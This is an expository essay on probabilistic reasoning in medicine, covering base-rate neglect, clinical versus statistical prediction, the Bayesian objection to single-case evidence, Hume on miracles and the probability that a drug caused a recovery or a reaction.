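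The reply implies that learning a harmless-looking fact about the case can make direct inference fail, and this problem is more general. Philosophers call a fact "admissible" if learning it leaves a direct inference intact. Wallmann and Hawthorne, in *Admissibility troubles for Bayesian direct inference principles*, show that several kinds of innocent-looking statement are inadmissible on any Bayesian account. *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* (2020) finds the same problem in a more elaborate theory that allows probabilities of probabilities.

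Williamson's method has a practical use whether or not the die refutes the standard theory. Breast cancer researchers had a clinical dataset of 4,731 patients and two genetic datasets of 502 and 119 cases, but none included every variable they wanted to connect. Maximising entropy gave them one model that fits all the datasets and adds no associations beyond those the data require. This is a reasonable default, but such a model could miss a real link between a gene and a clinical trait if no dataset recorded both.

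### Reading a median prognosis

Patients often receive a prognosis as a median, the value that half of patients fall below and half exceed. The evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould, in *The Median Isn't the Message* (2013 reprint), recalls learning in July 1982 that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a rare cancer. According to the medical literature, it was incurable, with a median survival of eight months after discovery. He thought most people would read this as "I will probably be dead in eight months".

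Gould saw that half of patients live longer than the median and asked whether he was likely to be one of them. He was young, doctors had found the disease fairly early, and he would get excellent treatment. In effect, he placed himself in a narrower reference class with a better outlook.

He also asked how long the survivors lived. Nobody can survive for less than zero months, so the half who die first all die within eight months, while the other half may live for years. Consider an invented group of nine patients with the same median, who survive for 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 11, 18, 40 and 120 months. Their mean survival is 23 months, almost three times the median, because of the two longest survivors. The outlook also changes with time, as the four patients still alive after eight months have a median survival of 29 months from diagnosis.

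Gould found that the real distribution had a tail lasting several years. He added that this distribution described patients on conventional treatment, while he was about to start an experimental one. The Society Pages reports that he lived for another 20 years and died of a different cancer.

Gould's reading of the median would have been just as correct if he had died after three months. His survival is also not evidence for the essay's claim that understanding the statistics helped save his life by keeping him hopeful. He believed that patients with positive attitudes tend to live longer, but a 2007 study of 1,093 people with head and neck cancer, led by James Coyne, found that emotional well-being did not predict survival.

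### From a trial to a patient

Fuller and Flores (2015), in *The Risk GP Model*, describe how evidence-based medicine teaches doctors to make predictions. "GP" stands for generalisation and particularisation. A doctor generalises by applying a study's result to a wider group of patients, and particularises by turning the group's figure into a probability for one patient.

One example is a woman with 19 points on the Framingham scale, which scores risk factors for heart attacks, strokes and related events. About 25% of untreated women with this score have such an event within ten years. Trials with 90,056 participants found that statins, which lower cholesterol, reduce the risk by about a fifth. Her doctor assumes that this relative reduction also holds for women with 19 points, so their risk on a statin should be 20%. The doctor tells the patient that the drug would lower her own risk from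 25% to 20%.

To generalise, the doctor has to assume that the study's participants resemble the wider group in whatever affects the result. Trials often exclude older people, people with several diseases and people on several medicines, though doctors commonly see such patients. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that an effect's exact size carries over only if the same causes operate in both groups and are equally common, and that nobody ever knows this much. But a doctor may not need the exact size, since she would probably make the same decision if the statin lowered this patient's risk to 21% instead of 20%.

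To apply a group's figures to one patient, the doctor must assume that the patient belongs to the group. This assumption may be wrong when the group is people with a particular disease and the diagnosis is uncertain. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of having a disease, and that half of people with the disease will need surgery, compared with 10% of people without it. The patient's chance of needing surgery is 34% (60% × 50% + 40% × 10%), whereas a doctor who treated the diagnosis as certain would estimate 50%.

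Fuller and Flores add that each member of the group must be equally likely to be the patient the doctor is assessing. If two people in a group of 100 will have a heart attack and the doctor picks a patient from the group at random, the chance of picking one of the two is 2%. If one of them is ten times as likely as anyone else to see the doctor, the chance that the patient is one of the two rises to about 10%. This could easily happen, since people with vague chest pains are more likely to have their hearts checked. Fuller and Flores also object that a patient in the north of Scotland is very unlikely to see a doctor in south Wales. This matters only if distance is related to risk, so the requirement is stricter than necessary.

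Doctors can also reason from the mechanism behind a disease or treatment. If a patient takes her statin irregularly and her cholesterol falls by only half the intended amount, her doctor might expect her risk to drop from 25% to 22.5%. A doctor who doubts that an osteoporosis drug will help a frail patient can reason that falls cause most of the fractures and suggest ways to prevent falls at home. This kind of reasoning is useful when the mechanism is simple and well understood. But doctors also had a theory to explain why bloodletting should cure pneumonia, so a plausible mechanism can't replace a comparison of outcomes.

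### How well doctors estimate probabilities

In 1978 Ward Casscells and two colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. Among 1,000 people, the test should flag the one who has the disease and about 50 who don't, so the answer is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 got this right, and the most common answer was 95%.

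Four decades later, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, put nearly the same question to 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The median answer was again 95%. They also described four realistic patients and asked for the probability of disease before and after a test. The table compares the median answers with the ranges that a panel of experts drew from published research:

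| Suspected disease and test | Before the test: estimate (evidence) | After a positive test: estimate (evidence) | Likelihood ratio: implied (evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 4.8 (2.6) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 44 (13–33) |
| Heart disease, exercise stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 21 (2.0–2.7) |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 9.0 (9.0) |

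Morgan and colleagues calculated the likelihood ratio implied by each person's odds before and after the test. This separates mistakes about the patient from mistakes about the test. For the urine culture, the median ratio was exactly right, so the high final estimates came from a starting estimate at least 20 times too high. The mammogram estimates were similar. Someone who starts at 5% and applies the published likelihood ratios should end up between 41% and 63%, and the median answer was 50%. For the stress test, however, a positive result should raise the probability from 10% to about 20%, but the median answer was 70%.

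Much of the error comes from how people handle base rates, even when they can judge a test's strength fairly well. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family physicians gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance of breast cancer before any test, when the evidence supported 0.2%. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found varying degrees of base rate neglect among surgeons.

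Combining probabilities is also hard. *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* reports that 78.1% of physicians gave a two-step sequence a higher chance of success than they gave at least one of its steps. A sequence cannot be more likely to succeed than either of its steps, because it succeeds only if both do.

These are answers to written questions, and more than half of the people in Morgan and colleagues' survey were still in training. Doctors may also manage well without accurate probabilities if they know from practice when a patient needs treatment. But the survey gives some reason for concern about treatment too, because 72.5% of respondents would still have prescribed antibiotics after a negative chest X-ray, when the chance of pneumonia was 10% to 19% based on the evidence. Some may have judged that missing a pneumonia is much worse than giving an unnecessary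 antibiotic, which can be reasonable. However, the median estimate of the chance of pneumonia was 50%, which suggests that many thought it far more likely than it was.

### When to override a formula

If doctors estimate probabilities poorly, a formula might do better. The psychologist Paul Meehl made this case in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), but he also described when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg. You should drop the prediction, even though the data behind it include no one with a broken leg.

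The professor's broken leg is a good reason to depart from his usual rate of cinema-going because anyone can verify the break and its effect is obvious. It puts him in a narrower reference class whose rate we know from general experience. A doctor's feeling that a patient "doesn't seem the type" to relapse can't be verified in the same way, and its connection to relapse isn't obvious.

Bayes' rule shows how strong a doctor's reason for reversing a formula's prediction must be. Suppose the formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right 80% of the time, so the odds that a given prediction is wrong are 1 to 4. Reversing a prediction improves accuracy only if the prediction is more likely wrong than right. The doctor therefore needs a sign that is more than four times as common when the formula is wrong as when it is right. If the formula is right 90% of the time, the sign must be more than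 nine times as common.

Doctors tend to see too many patients as exceptions to a statistical formula. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians knew a formula's conclusion and could depart from it. They reported that the clinicians' changes were wrong more often than right.

The largest comparison of clinicians and formulas, a 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, covered 136 studies in medicine and psychology. Formulas and other mechanical rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Clinicians' experience made no clear difference, and clinicians did worse relative to formulas when they had information from interviews. In a 2006 meta-analysis of mental health predictions led by Stefanía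 Ægisdóttir, statistical methods had a 13% advantage in the most rigorous set of studies.

In many of Grove's studies, clinicians and formulas were about equally accurate, so the results don't show that clinical judgment is worthless. But they put the burden of proof on the clinician, at least where a formula has been tested on similar patients. The comparison is less favourable to formulas where none has been tested this way. The schizophrenia models, for example, did little better than guessing in new trials. Most of these studies also tested predictions of outcomes, not of treatment effects.

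### When to trust a doctor over a trial

A simple way to apply a trial's result is to give everyone the option that did better on average. Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright have advised patients to find a doctor who knows that "you and the average are not the same". Shahn and Stensrud (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, ask how a patient could tell whether a doctor can use that difference to get better results than giving everyone the same option.

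Some researchers compare average outcomes in one population under three policies: treating everyone, treating no one, and usual care, in which doctors decide case by case. If usual care does better than both fixed policies, patients do better on average by following their doctors' advice than by following the trial's average result. Similarly, in Mueller and Pearl's invented drug example, more men survive when they choose for themselves whether to take the drug than when all or none of them take it.

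Shahn and Stensrud's main result covers the case where usual care does better than treating no one but worse than treating everyone. Some doctors might still do at least as well as treating everyone, while others pull the average down. Call the average outcomes T (treat everyone), C (treat no one) and U (usual care), and assume that no doctor's choices produce a worse average than C. If a share *s* of patients see doctors whose choices produce at least T, usual care must average at least *s*T + (1 − *s*)C. Rearranging gives:

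*s* ≤ (U − C) / (T − C)

Suppose treating everyone improves the average outcome by 25 percentage points over treating no one, and usual care improves it by 5. At most 5/25, or 20%, of patients see a doctor who does at least as well as treating everyone. At most 5/30, or about 17%, see a doctor who does better than treating everyone by 5 points or more.

A patient may have reasons to think that her own doctor is unusually good. To see how strong those reasons must be, suppose 17% of doctors are 5 points better than treating everyone and the rest are all equally bad. The rest must then be 25 points worse than treating everyone. If she follows her doctor instead of the trial, she risks losing 25 points to gain 5, so she should do it only if she is more than 83% sure that her doctor is one of the good ones.

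The 20% is an upper limit that includes any doctors who treat everybody, so the share who are skilled at choosing could be zero. The doctors in the example also choose remarkably badly. In one version, they treat 75% of patients and gain 5 points, when choosing the same number of patients at random would have gained about 19. With random choices, the upper limit would be 75%, which would tell a patient very little about whether to trust her doctor. The method is therefore most informative when doctors choose badly or treat few of the patients who would benefit.

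The assumptions behind Shahn and Stensrud's limit may fail. Patients who need a treatment may seek out doctors who favour it, and some doctors may get worse results than they would by treating no one. Shahn and Stensrud also note that their analysis doesn't account for how confident a doctor is about a particular patient. Their limit applies to a doctor's choices across all patients, while Meehl's broken leg example concerns a single decision. A doctor whose overall results are worse than they would be if everyone were treated can still be right to withhold a drug from a patient with a known severe allergy to it.

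## The Bayesian objection to inference from a single case

Doctors who trust their own judgment over a trial's average often do so because they remember particular patients. Bayes' rule seems to imply that they should have learned very little from any one of them. No single text sets out this objection in full, but it can be reconstructed from points that philosophers, statisticians and doctors have made separately:

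1. A recovery supports the claim that a treatment works only to the extent that the recovery is more probable if the treatment works than if it doesn't.
2. Many patients recover without treatment, so one recovery is not much more probable if the treatment works.
3. Most newly proposed treatments don't work, so the claim starts with a low probability.
4. People report striking recoveries and seldom report failures, so the recoveries we hear about are weaker evidence than they seem.

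The claim that the treatment works therefore remains improbable after one recovery.

The premise about likelihood ratios follows from Bayes' rule. *Prior Probability*, an article on Science-Based Medicine, a website critical of unproven treatments, recommends the rule for judging clinical trials because it makes doctors consider evidence from outside the trial. Claude Bernard relied on the premise about natural recovery when he asked physicians whether they had tried doing nothing. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues for low priors in his book *Medical Nihilism* (2018). David Hume's essay on miracles (1748) warns that people's love of wonder makes them spread false reports.

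### The argument in numbers

Suppose 30% of patients with some illness recover without treatment, and a new remedy would raise this to 60% if it works. A doctor thinks there is a 5% chance that it works. She tries it on one patient, who recovers.

The prior odds are 1 to 19 and the likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 30%, or 2. The posterior odds are therefore 2 to 19, a probability of 9.5%. If three patients in a row recover, the combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, and the probability rises to 30%. The probability passes 50% after five recoveries in a row. A failure has a ratio of 40% divided by 70%, or 0.57, so two recoveries and a failure leave the probability at 11%.

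The result changes completely if recovery without treatment is rare, and changes back if we hear about the case in a certain way:

| What we learn | Recovery rate without treatment | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the remedy works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient took it and recovered | 30% | 2 | 9.5% |
| Three patients in a row recovered | 30% | 8 | 30% |
| One patient took it and recovered | 0.1% | 600 | 97% |
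| At least one of 2,000 patients recovered | 0.1% | 1.16 | 6% |

These figures depend on what "works" means. If it meant raising recovery from 30% to 33%, the likelihood ratio for one recovery would be only 1.1, and the probability that the treatment works would rise from 5% to 5.5%. Single cases are therefore especially poor evidence of modest benefits.

Likelihood ratios depend partly on how fully the doctor describes the evidence. "The patient recovered" may have a ratio of 2, while "the patient recovered within an hour, after ten years of illness" may have a much higher one, because few people recover that way without treatment. A defender of case reports can accept Bayes' rule and reply that a detailed report often contains stronger evidence than the outcome alone provides.

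### Patients who would have recovered anyway

Symptoms vary over time, as Science-Based Medicine points out, and people tend to try remedies when they feel worst. Suppose a woman's back pain averages 5 on a ten-point scale but varies from week to week, and she tries a useless remedy in a week when it reaches 8. If the correlation between her pain in one week and the next is 0.2, her expected pain a week later is 5 + 0.2 × (8 − 5), or 5.6. She will probably feel much better and may well credit the remedy. Statisticians call this kind of improvement regression to the mean, and it happens because an unusually bad week is partly bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat in full.

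The doctor therefore needs the background recovery rate among people who have just had an unusually bad spell, which is often higher than the rate among everyone with the illness. If 50% of such people recover anyway and the remedy would raise this to 75%, the likelihood ratio for one recovery is 1.5 instead of 2, and the probability that the remedy works is 7.3% instead of 9.5%.

Even many cases may be weak evidence when both the treatment and the outcome are common. *Showing Causation in the Absence of Controlled Studies*, an article on a lawyer's website, quotes a 2005 position paper by the Teratology Society, whose members study birth defects. The society called it unsatisfactory to rely on multiple case reports alone, given how common both exposures and bad pregnancy outcomes can be. If 3% of babies have a birth defect whether or not their mothers took a certain drug, a million pregnant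 women who take it will have about 30,000 affected babies.

But this premise is false for some illnesses. Almost nobody recovers from rabies once symptoms appear. If the background recovery rate is 1 in 1,000, a single recovery raises a 5% prior to 97%. The same article quotes Jeffrey Aronson and Manfred Hauben, who argue that some drug reactions are so distinctive that one well-documented case needs no further verification.

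### The cases people hear about

The last row of the table has the same low background rate, yet the probability falls back to 6%. If the remedy is useless, the chance that none of 2,000 patients recovers is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%, so the chance that at least one does is 86.5%. If the remedy works, at least one recovery is practically certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.865, or about 1.16.

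The patient's notes might be identical in both cases, but what we can infer from them depends on how we came to read them. If a doctor treated one patient and would have told us the result whatever happened, the 97% is correct. If we would have heard about any recovery among 2,000 patients and nothing about the rest, we have learned almost nothing. We could tell whether the remedy works from the total number of recoveries, which should be about 1,200 if it does and about 2 if it doesn't.

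Selective reporting also weakens runs of successes. Suppose that 100 doctors each give the remedy to three patients when the background rate is 30%, and that we hear only that at least one doctor saw all three recover. This would happen 94% of the time even if the remedy were useless, so the likelihood ratio is 1.07 instead of 8, and the probability that the remedy works is 5.3% instead of 30%.

How much this weakens the evidence depends on the number of patients we don't hear about. With a background rate of 1 in 1,000, news of at least one recovery among ten patients still gives a probability of 84%. A reader who knows that a drug is new and few people have taken it can therefore take a surprising case more seriously than one about a remedy that millions of people use.

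A doctor is also in a better position than her readers because she knows roughly how many patients she has treated, so she and a reader can rationally draw different conclusions from the same case. Her advantage is smaller if she remembers her successes better than her failures.

### Hume on miracles

Hume similarly argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be "more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish". Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, puts this in terms of probability. Let m be the probability of the event and f the probability that testimony of this kind is false, whatever it reports. The chance of a true report of the event is m(1 − f), and the chance of a false one is (1 − m)f. A true report is more likely than a false one only if m is greater than f.

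Millican illustrates the rule with a genetic condition that affects one person in a million and a test that gives the wrong answer one time in a thousand. A positive result raises the probability of having the condition to only 1 in 1,002. Hume would have got this right, and Millican credits him with anticipating the psychologists who identified base rate neglect more than two centuries later.

In *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles* (1993), the philosopher John Earman reads Hume's maxim as requiring only that the testimony make the miracle more probable than not, which is true but is no argument against miracles. On his account, good enough testimony can overcome any prior probability above zero. If each of 20 independent reports had a likelihood ratio of 2, together they would multiply the odds by about a million.

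Richard Price, who arranged the publication of Bayes' essay, had found a harder problem for Hume. We believe a newspaper that says ticket 11,423 won the lottery, although that ticket was very unlikely to win. Suppose there are 50,000 tickets and the newspaper prints a wrong number one time in a hundred. The chance of a false report is then 1%, while the chance of that ticket winning is only 0.002%, so under Hume's rule, as Millican states it, we should reject the report.

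Bayes' rule gives a different answer. To print 11,423 when another ticket won, the newspaper would have to make a mistake and pick that number out of the 49,999 wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ (0.01 ÷ 49,999), and the prior odds are 1 to 49,999. Multiplying them gives odds of 99 to 1 that 11,423 won, however many tickets there are.

So a low prior alone doesn't make a report incredible, but it does when mistakes tend to produce that particular report. A misreported lottery number could be any number, but in Millican's example, someone looking across a foggy loch is more likely to mistake a log for a monster than the reverse. Price accepted that improbable events can tempt people to deceive, and Earman thinks this concession is enough for a reasonable argument against religious miracles. If the prior is 1 in 100 million, the chance that a believer reports a miracle that didn't happen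 is surely much higher.

False reports of cures are more like the monster than the lottery number, because nearly all of them say the treatment worked. Selective reporting and the low prior together therefore weaken the inference from a single case more than the low prior would alone.

The comparison with miracles has limits. Hume doubted that the events had happened, while readers of a case report usually accept that the patient recovered and doubt only the cause. A new drug can also work without breaking any law of nature, so a prior of 1 in 100 million that it works would be too low.

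### What became of early warnings about drugs

Two studies followed up doctors' first suspicions that a drug had harmed someone. They concern side effects instead of cures, but the inference has the same form. A patient takes a drug, something happens, and the doctor suspects the drug caused it.

Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, searched the 1963 issues of four leading medical journals and found 52 first reports. Five came from deliberate studies, and the other 47 were anecdotal, often describing a single patient. Venning then looked for confirmation in textbooks, databases and official files covering the next 18 years.

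| Type of anecdotal report | Reports | Accepted as correct by 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| The reaction was immediate, occurred where the drug was applied, or was already known from another form or brand of the drug | 14 | 14 |
| Other evidence was convincing, such as a reaction that returned with a second dose or that the drug's pharmacology predicted | 14 | 14 |
| The report needed verification | 19 | 7 |
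| Total | 47 | 35 |

Venning accepted 28 reports because the original evidence was convincing, so the result does not show that later research confirmed three-quarters of the reports. In one of the 28, doctors suspected that the drug phenoxypropazine had damaged two patients' livers. Nobody could verify this later, because the drug had left the market.

The 19 reports that needed verification are the best test of the objection, since they contained the least evidence beyond the order of events. Researchers later verified 7 of them, or 37%, though with so few reports the 95% interval is wide, from about 19% to 59%. One of the seven was a suspicion that the contraceptive pill could cause heart attacks, which took 13 years to be generally accepted.

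Nobody refuted the other 12. Eight involved rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, and no further cases with the same drugs were published. These eight reports may have been false alarms, or real reactions too rare to turn up again. The other four involved more common problems, such as hair loss and cancer, which only a study with a comparison group could have linked to a drug. There were further anecdotes of hair loss on the pill and cancer on the drug hydrallazine, but Venning rightly refused to count them as verification because both conditions are common anyway.

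In *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (2006), Loke, Price and colleagues examined 63 suspected reactions that five journals had reported in 1997. By 2003, 52 of them (83%) had received no further detailed evaluation. Controlled studies supported the suspicion in only three cases, or about 5%. This is not an estimate of how many suspicions were true, because most were never evaluated in detail. If all 52 of those were true, the share would be at least 87%.

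Loke and colleagues concluded that such reports have limited value because researchers seldom follow them up. This criticizes the lack of follow-up as much as the reports themselves. One reference book added warnings about 15 of the suspected reactions and another about seven, although in each book only one of the added reactions had been confirmed.

Venning's 37% is a posterior, like the 9.5% in the example, but much higher. It is the share of suspicions that proved true among those that a doctor thought worth writing up and an editor thought worth printing. If each report had a likelihood ratio of 2, a posterior of 37% would imply a prior of about 23%. That is far above the example's prior of 5%, so the objection may understate how often doctors' published suspicions of side effects are right. Cures may be different, because a drug can disturb the body in many ways, few of which will cure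 a disease.

### Stegenga's case for low priors

Stegenga argues that we should have little confidence in most medical treatments, a view he calls medical nihilism. He makes exceptions for "magic bullets" such as insulin and antibiotics. He thinks the prior probability that a given treatment works is low because most diseases have complex causes, so few drugs will hit the right target without having many other effects. He also points out that doctors have abandoned many treatments they once believed in.

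His main target is evidence from trials, which he assesses with Bayes' rule in this form:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

H is the hypothesis that a treatment is effective, and E is a finding of a small benefit in one or more trials. Stegenga argues that P(E) is high because biased methods and commercial interests make such findings common whether or not drugs work. He also argues that P(E|H) is low because effective drugs should produce larger and more consistent benefits. With a low P(H) as well, P(H|E) must be low. If he is right about trials, a single recovery with no comparison group deserves even less confidence.

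Fuller (2020), in *Medical Nihilism by Jacob Stegenga*, replies that the conclusion doesn't follow without a numerical definition of "low". If P(H) and P(E|H) are both 0.5 and P(E) is 0.25, then P(H|E) is 1. These figures satisfy Bayes' rule, but they require that trials never find a small benefit from an ineffective drug, which is the opposite of what Stegenga says about bias. Fuller's general complaint is still fair, because the conclusion depends on numbers that Stegenga declines to give.

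Sanavio (2026), in *Jacob Stegenga*, objects that Stegenga doesn't make clear what E refers to and neglects moderately effective treatments, such as cancer drugs that help patients live with an incurable disease. Howick (2018), in *Medical Nihilism*, accepts Stegenga's main argument but asks what good evidence would look like on Stegenga's view. Stegenga says he would take aspirin for a headache, yet a systematic review found no high-quality evidence that aspirin is a good cure for tension headaches.

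Several studies can help set the prior. Fuller cites a review by Vinay Prasad and colleagues of 363 tests of established medical practices, published in one journal over ten years. The tests contradicted 146 of the practices, confirmed 138 and were inconclusive about 79. That suggests a prior of around 50% for an untested practice. Fuller warns that the sample may be unrepresentative and that some of the practices were not treatments.

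In *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, Howick, Koletsi and colleagues examined 1,567 interventions that reviewers had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care. Only 87, or 5.6%, had high-quality evidence of benefit on the first main outcome the review listed. This seems to support a much lower figure, but only 158 of the interventions had high-quality evidence of any kind on that outcome, and the 87 are 55% of those. For most of the others, the evidence was too weak to show whether they worked. As with Loke's drug reactions, a low rate of confirmation can result from a lack of good tests.

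Chalmers (1997) raised the question in a letter to the *British Medical Journal* titled *What is the prior probability of a proposed new treatment being superior*. He later co-wrote a Cochrane review, *New treatments versus established treatments in randomized trials*, which answered it for one group of treatments using 743 publicly funded trials with 297,744 patients. Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, but few did much better.

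If the doctor's prior were 50% instead of 5%, one recovery would raise it to 67% and three in a row would raise it to 89%. But the Cochrane figure doesn't justify a 50% prior for her remedy, because it includes any advantage over an existing treatment, while her hypothesis is that the remedy doubles the recovery rate. The treatments it covers had also done well enough in earlier research for somebody to fund a trial. A herb that a neighbour recommends has not met that standard, and for many herbs a 5% prior would be too high.

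The premise that most new treatments don't work is therefore true of some groups of treatments and false of others, which brings back the problem of the reference class. Records of past trials can help doctors choose a prior. *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a method for using thousands of earlier medical trials as prior information. The method roughly halves the average squared error of the estimates, about the same improvement as doubling the number of patients.

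### A hypothesis that nobody had considered

Another reply is that a surprising case may suggest a hypothesis that had no prior. Before the first reports of AIDS in 1981, no doctor had given any probability to the idea that a new virus was destroying patients' immune systems. Bayes' rule is a method for revising a probability. Reppert notes in an essay on miracles that Bayesian theory is less clear about where the first probability comes from.

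This is a gap in the theory, and it weakens the claim that every new idea must have a precise low prior. But a doctor can ask how plausible the hypothesis would have seemed given everything she knew apart from this case. If she had already reserved some probability for "a cause I haven't thought of", she can also give part of it to the new idea.

She may be unable to narrow the answer down much. If any prior between 1% and 20% seems reasonable and the likelihood ratio is 2, one recovery gives a probability between 2% and 33%. With a ratio of 600, the range is 86% to 99%, so the vagueness of the prior hardly matters. The reply therefore gives little help when the case is weak and is usually unnecessary when it is strong.

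A hypothesis invented to explain a case also needs extra caution. A patient may take five drugs and have twenty symptoms over a year, which gives the doctor 100 drug-symptom pairs that could coincide by chance. If she picks the most striking pair and then calculates its likelihood ratio as if she had chosen it beforehand, she is reporting selectively from a single patient's notes. Looking for the same pair in new patients avoids this mistake.

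### Did the drug cure this patient?

The objection is strongest against the conclusion that a remedy works in general, but it also limits what the doctor can infer from one recovery about her next patient. In the example with a 5% prior and a 30% background rate, the first patient's recovery raises the next patient's chance of recovering on the remedy from 31.5% to 32.9%. It may still be reasonable to try the remedy if it is safe and cheap, since a 9.5% chance that it works means, on average, about 3 extra recoveries per hundred patients.

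Whether the remedy caused the first patient's recovery is a different question from whether it works in general. If trials have already shown that it raises the recovery rate from 30% to 60%, its low prior probability of working and the selective reporting of successes no longer matter. The doctor only has to consider whether this patient would have recovered without it.

Of every 100 patients who take the drug, 60 recover. Only 30 of the 100 would have recovered without it, so at most 30 of the 60 recoveries would have happened anyway. The drug therefore caused at least 30 of the 60. If we know nothing else relevant about a patient who took the drug and recovered, the probability that the drug caused the recovery is at least 50%.

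Statisticians call this the probability of causation. The figure of 50% is a minimum, because some of the 30 patients who would have recovered without the drug may stay ill on it. If all of them did, the drug would have caused all 60 recoveries. With p₁ as the recovery rate on the drug and p₀ as the rate without it, the general limits are:

max(0, 1 − p₀/p₁) ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

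These are the limits on the share of patients a drug helps, divided by the share who recover on it. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) describes them as the best available inference without further information or assumptions. For the pneumonia drug that raises recovery from 60% to 70%, the limits are 14% and 57%. The earlier figure of one in seven is the lower limit, which is exact only if the drug never prevents a recovery.

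In *The Probability of Causation*, Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) apply this reasoning to Ann, who takes aspirin for a headache and recovers. In a trial with people like her, 30% recovered with aspirin and 12% without it. Before she takes the aspirin, those two figures are all she needs to decide whether to take it. Once she has taken it and recovered, the probability that the aspirin cured her lies between 60% and 100%. Dawid rejected counterfactuals as a guide to treatment decisions, but he accepts that there is currently no way to answer this question about causation without them.

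The limits matter in court, where a person suing a drug company may have to show that the drug more probably than not caused an injury. Experts often say that this requires the drug to at least double the risk. Doubling the risk does put the probability of causation at 50% or more, but as Dawid and colleagues point out, a smaller increase doesn't prove that the probability is below 50%. The pneumonia drug raises the recovery rate by only a sixth, yet the probability that it caused a treated patient's recovery could be as high as 57%.

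Further facts about patients can narrow the range. Suppose that half of patients have a trait and that, among them, 60% recover on the drug and nobody recovers without it. Among the other half, 60% recover with or without the drug. The overall recovery rates are still 60% and 30%. If a patient with the trait takes the drug and recovers, the drug was certainly the cause. For a patient without the trait who does the same, the probability that the drug was the cause is between 0% and 67%. Even if we don't know whether the patient has the trait, the range shrinks from 50–100% to 50–83%. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) proves that limits calculated this way are the tightest possible without further assumptions.

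All these calculations assume that the patient resembles the people in the trial, including in ways that influenced the decision to take the drug. Someone who sees Ann take aspirin might infer that her headache is unusually bad. If it is, she was less likely than the trial's participants to recover without the drug.

Data on people who choose for themselves whether to take aspirin can help with this. Dawid and colleagues imagine a survey of people who make the choice as Ann does, in which 12% of everyone both goes without aspirin and recovers. The trial shows that only 12% would recover without aspirin, so everyone who would recover without it is among those who don't take it. Anyone who takes aspirin and recovers, including Ann, therefore would not have recovered without it.

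## Single cases that can establish a cause

One case can establish a cause if the outcome would almost never have occurred without it, because the lower limit on the probability of causation is then close to 100%. If 60% of patients recover on a drug and only 1 in 1,000 would recover without it, the limit is 99.8%, and a doctor can be almost certain that the drug cured any patient who took it and recovered.

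Drugs may cause a side effect only rarely, so "almost never" has to mean much less often than the drug causes the problem. Suppose a drug causes a blood disorder in 10 of every 100,000 people who take it. If 1 person in 100,000 gets the disorder anyway, the probability that the drug caused a given patient's disorder is at least 91%. If 100 in 100,000 get it anyway, the probability could be as low as 9%, even though the disorder is still uncommon.

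### Drug reactions that need no further proof

Some reactions could not happen at all without the drug. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds of reaction for which one well-documented case can be conclusive, or nearly so:

| Kind of reaction | Example | Evidence that the drug caused it |
|---|---|---|
| The drug forms deposits in the body | A kidney stone made of triamterene, a drug for high blood pressure | Chemical analysis of the stone |
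| The injury has a distinctive location or pattern | A mouth ulcer where a patient held an aspirin against the gum | The position of the ulcer |
| A test can reproduce the damage | Skin that reacts to sunlight while the patient takes a drug | Skin tests with and without the drug and light |
| The product infects the patient | Sepsis after treatment with BCG, a live bacterium | A match between the patient's bacteria and the product's |

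A stone made wholly or mostly of triamterene is conclusive evidence that the drug caused it, because nobody can form one without taking triamterene. The background rate is zero, so a doctor doesn't need to know how often the drug causes stones. A stone with only a trace of triamterene is much weaker evidence. The patient may already have had an ordinary stone, and some of the drug may have settled on it as it passed through the kidney. If triamterene is present in every stone it causes, but also in half of the ordinary stones of people who take it, finding a trace has a likelihood ratio of only 2.

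Kidney stones are common, but one made of triamterene can't form without the drug, so specifying what the stone was made of strengthened the case that the drug caused it. But a more precise description helps only if the suspected cause makes the added detail more likely than other causes do. Recording the day the stone appeared, for example, wouldn't help identify the cause.

The location of an injury can be nearly as informative as a deposit. Some cancer drugs destroy tissue if they leak out of the vein during an infusion, and damage around the leak has no other likely explanation. But such a case may not show which part of the treatment was responsible. In Nicolau's syndrome, skin dies around the site of an injection into a muscle because something has blocked its blood supply. The injection clearly caused the damage, but the needle, the volume of fluid and the drug may each have contributed.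 Similarly, some people who react to an injected drug may be allergic to latex in its container. Aronson and Hauben suggest treating these as definitive reactions to the whole product instead of to the drug.

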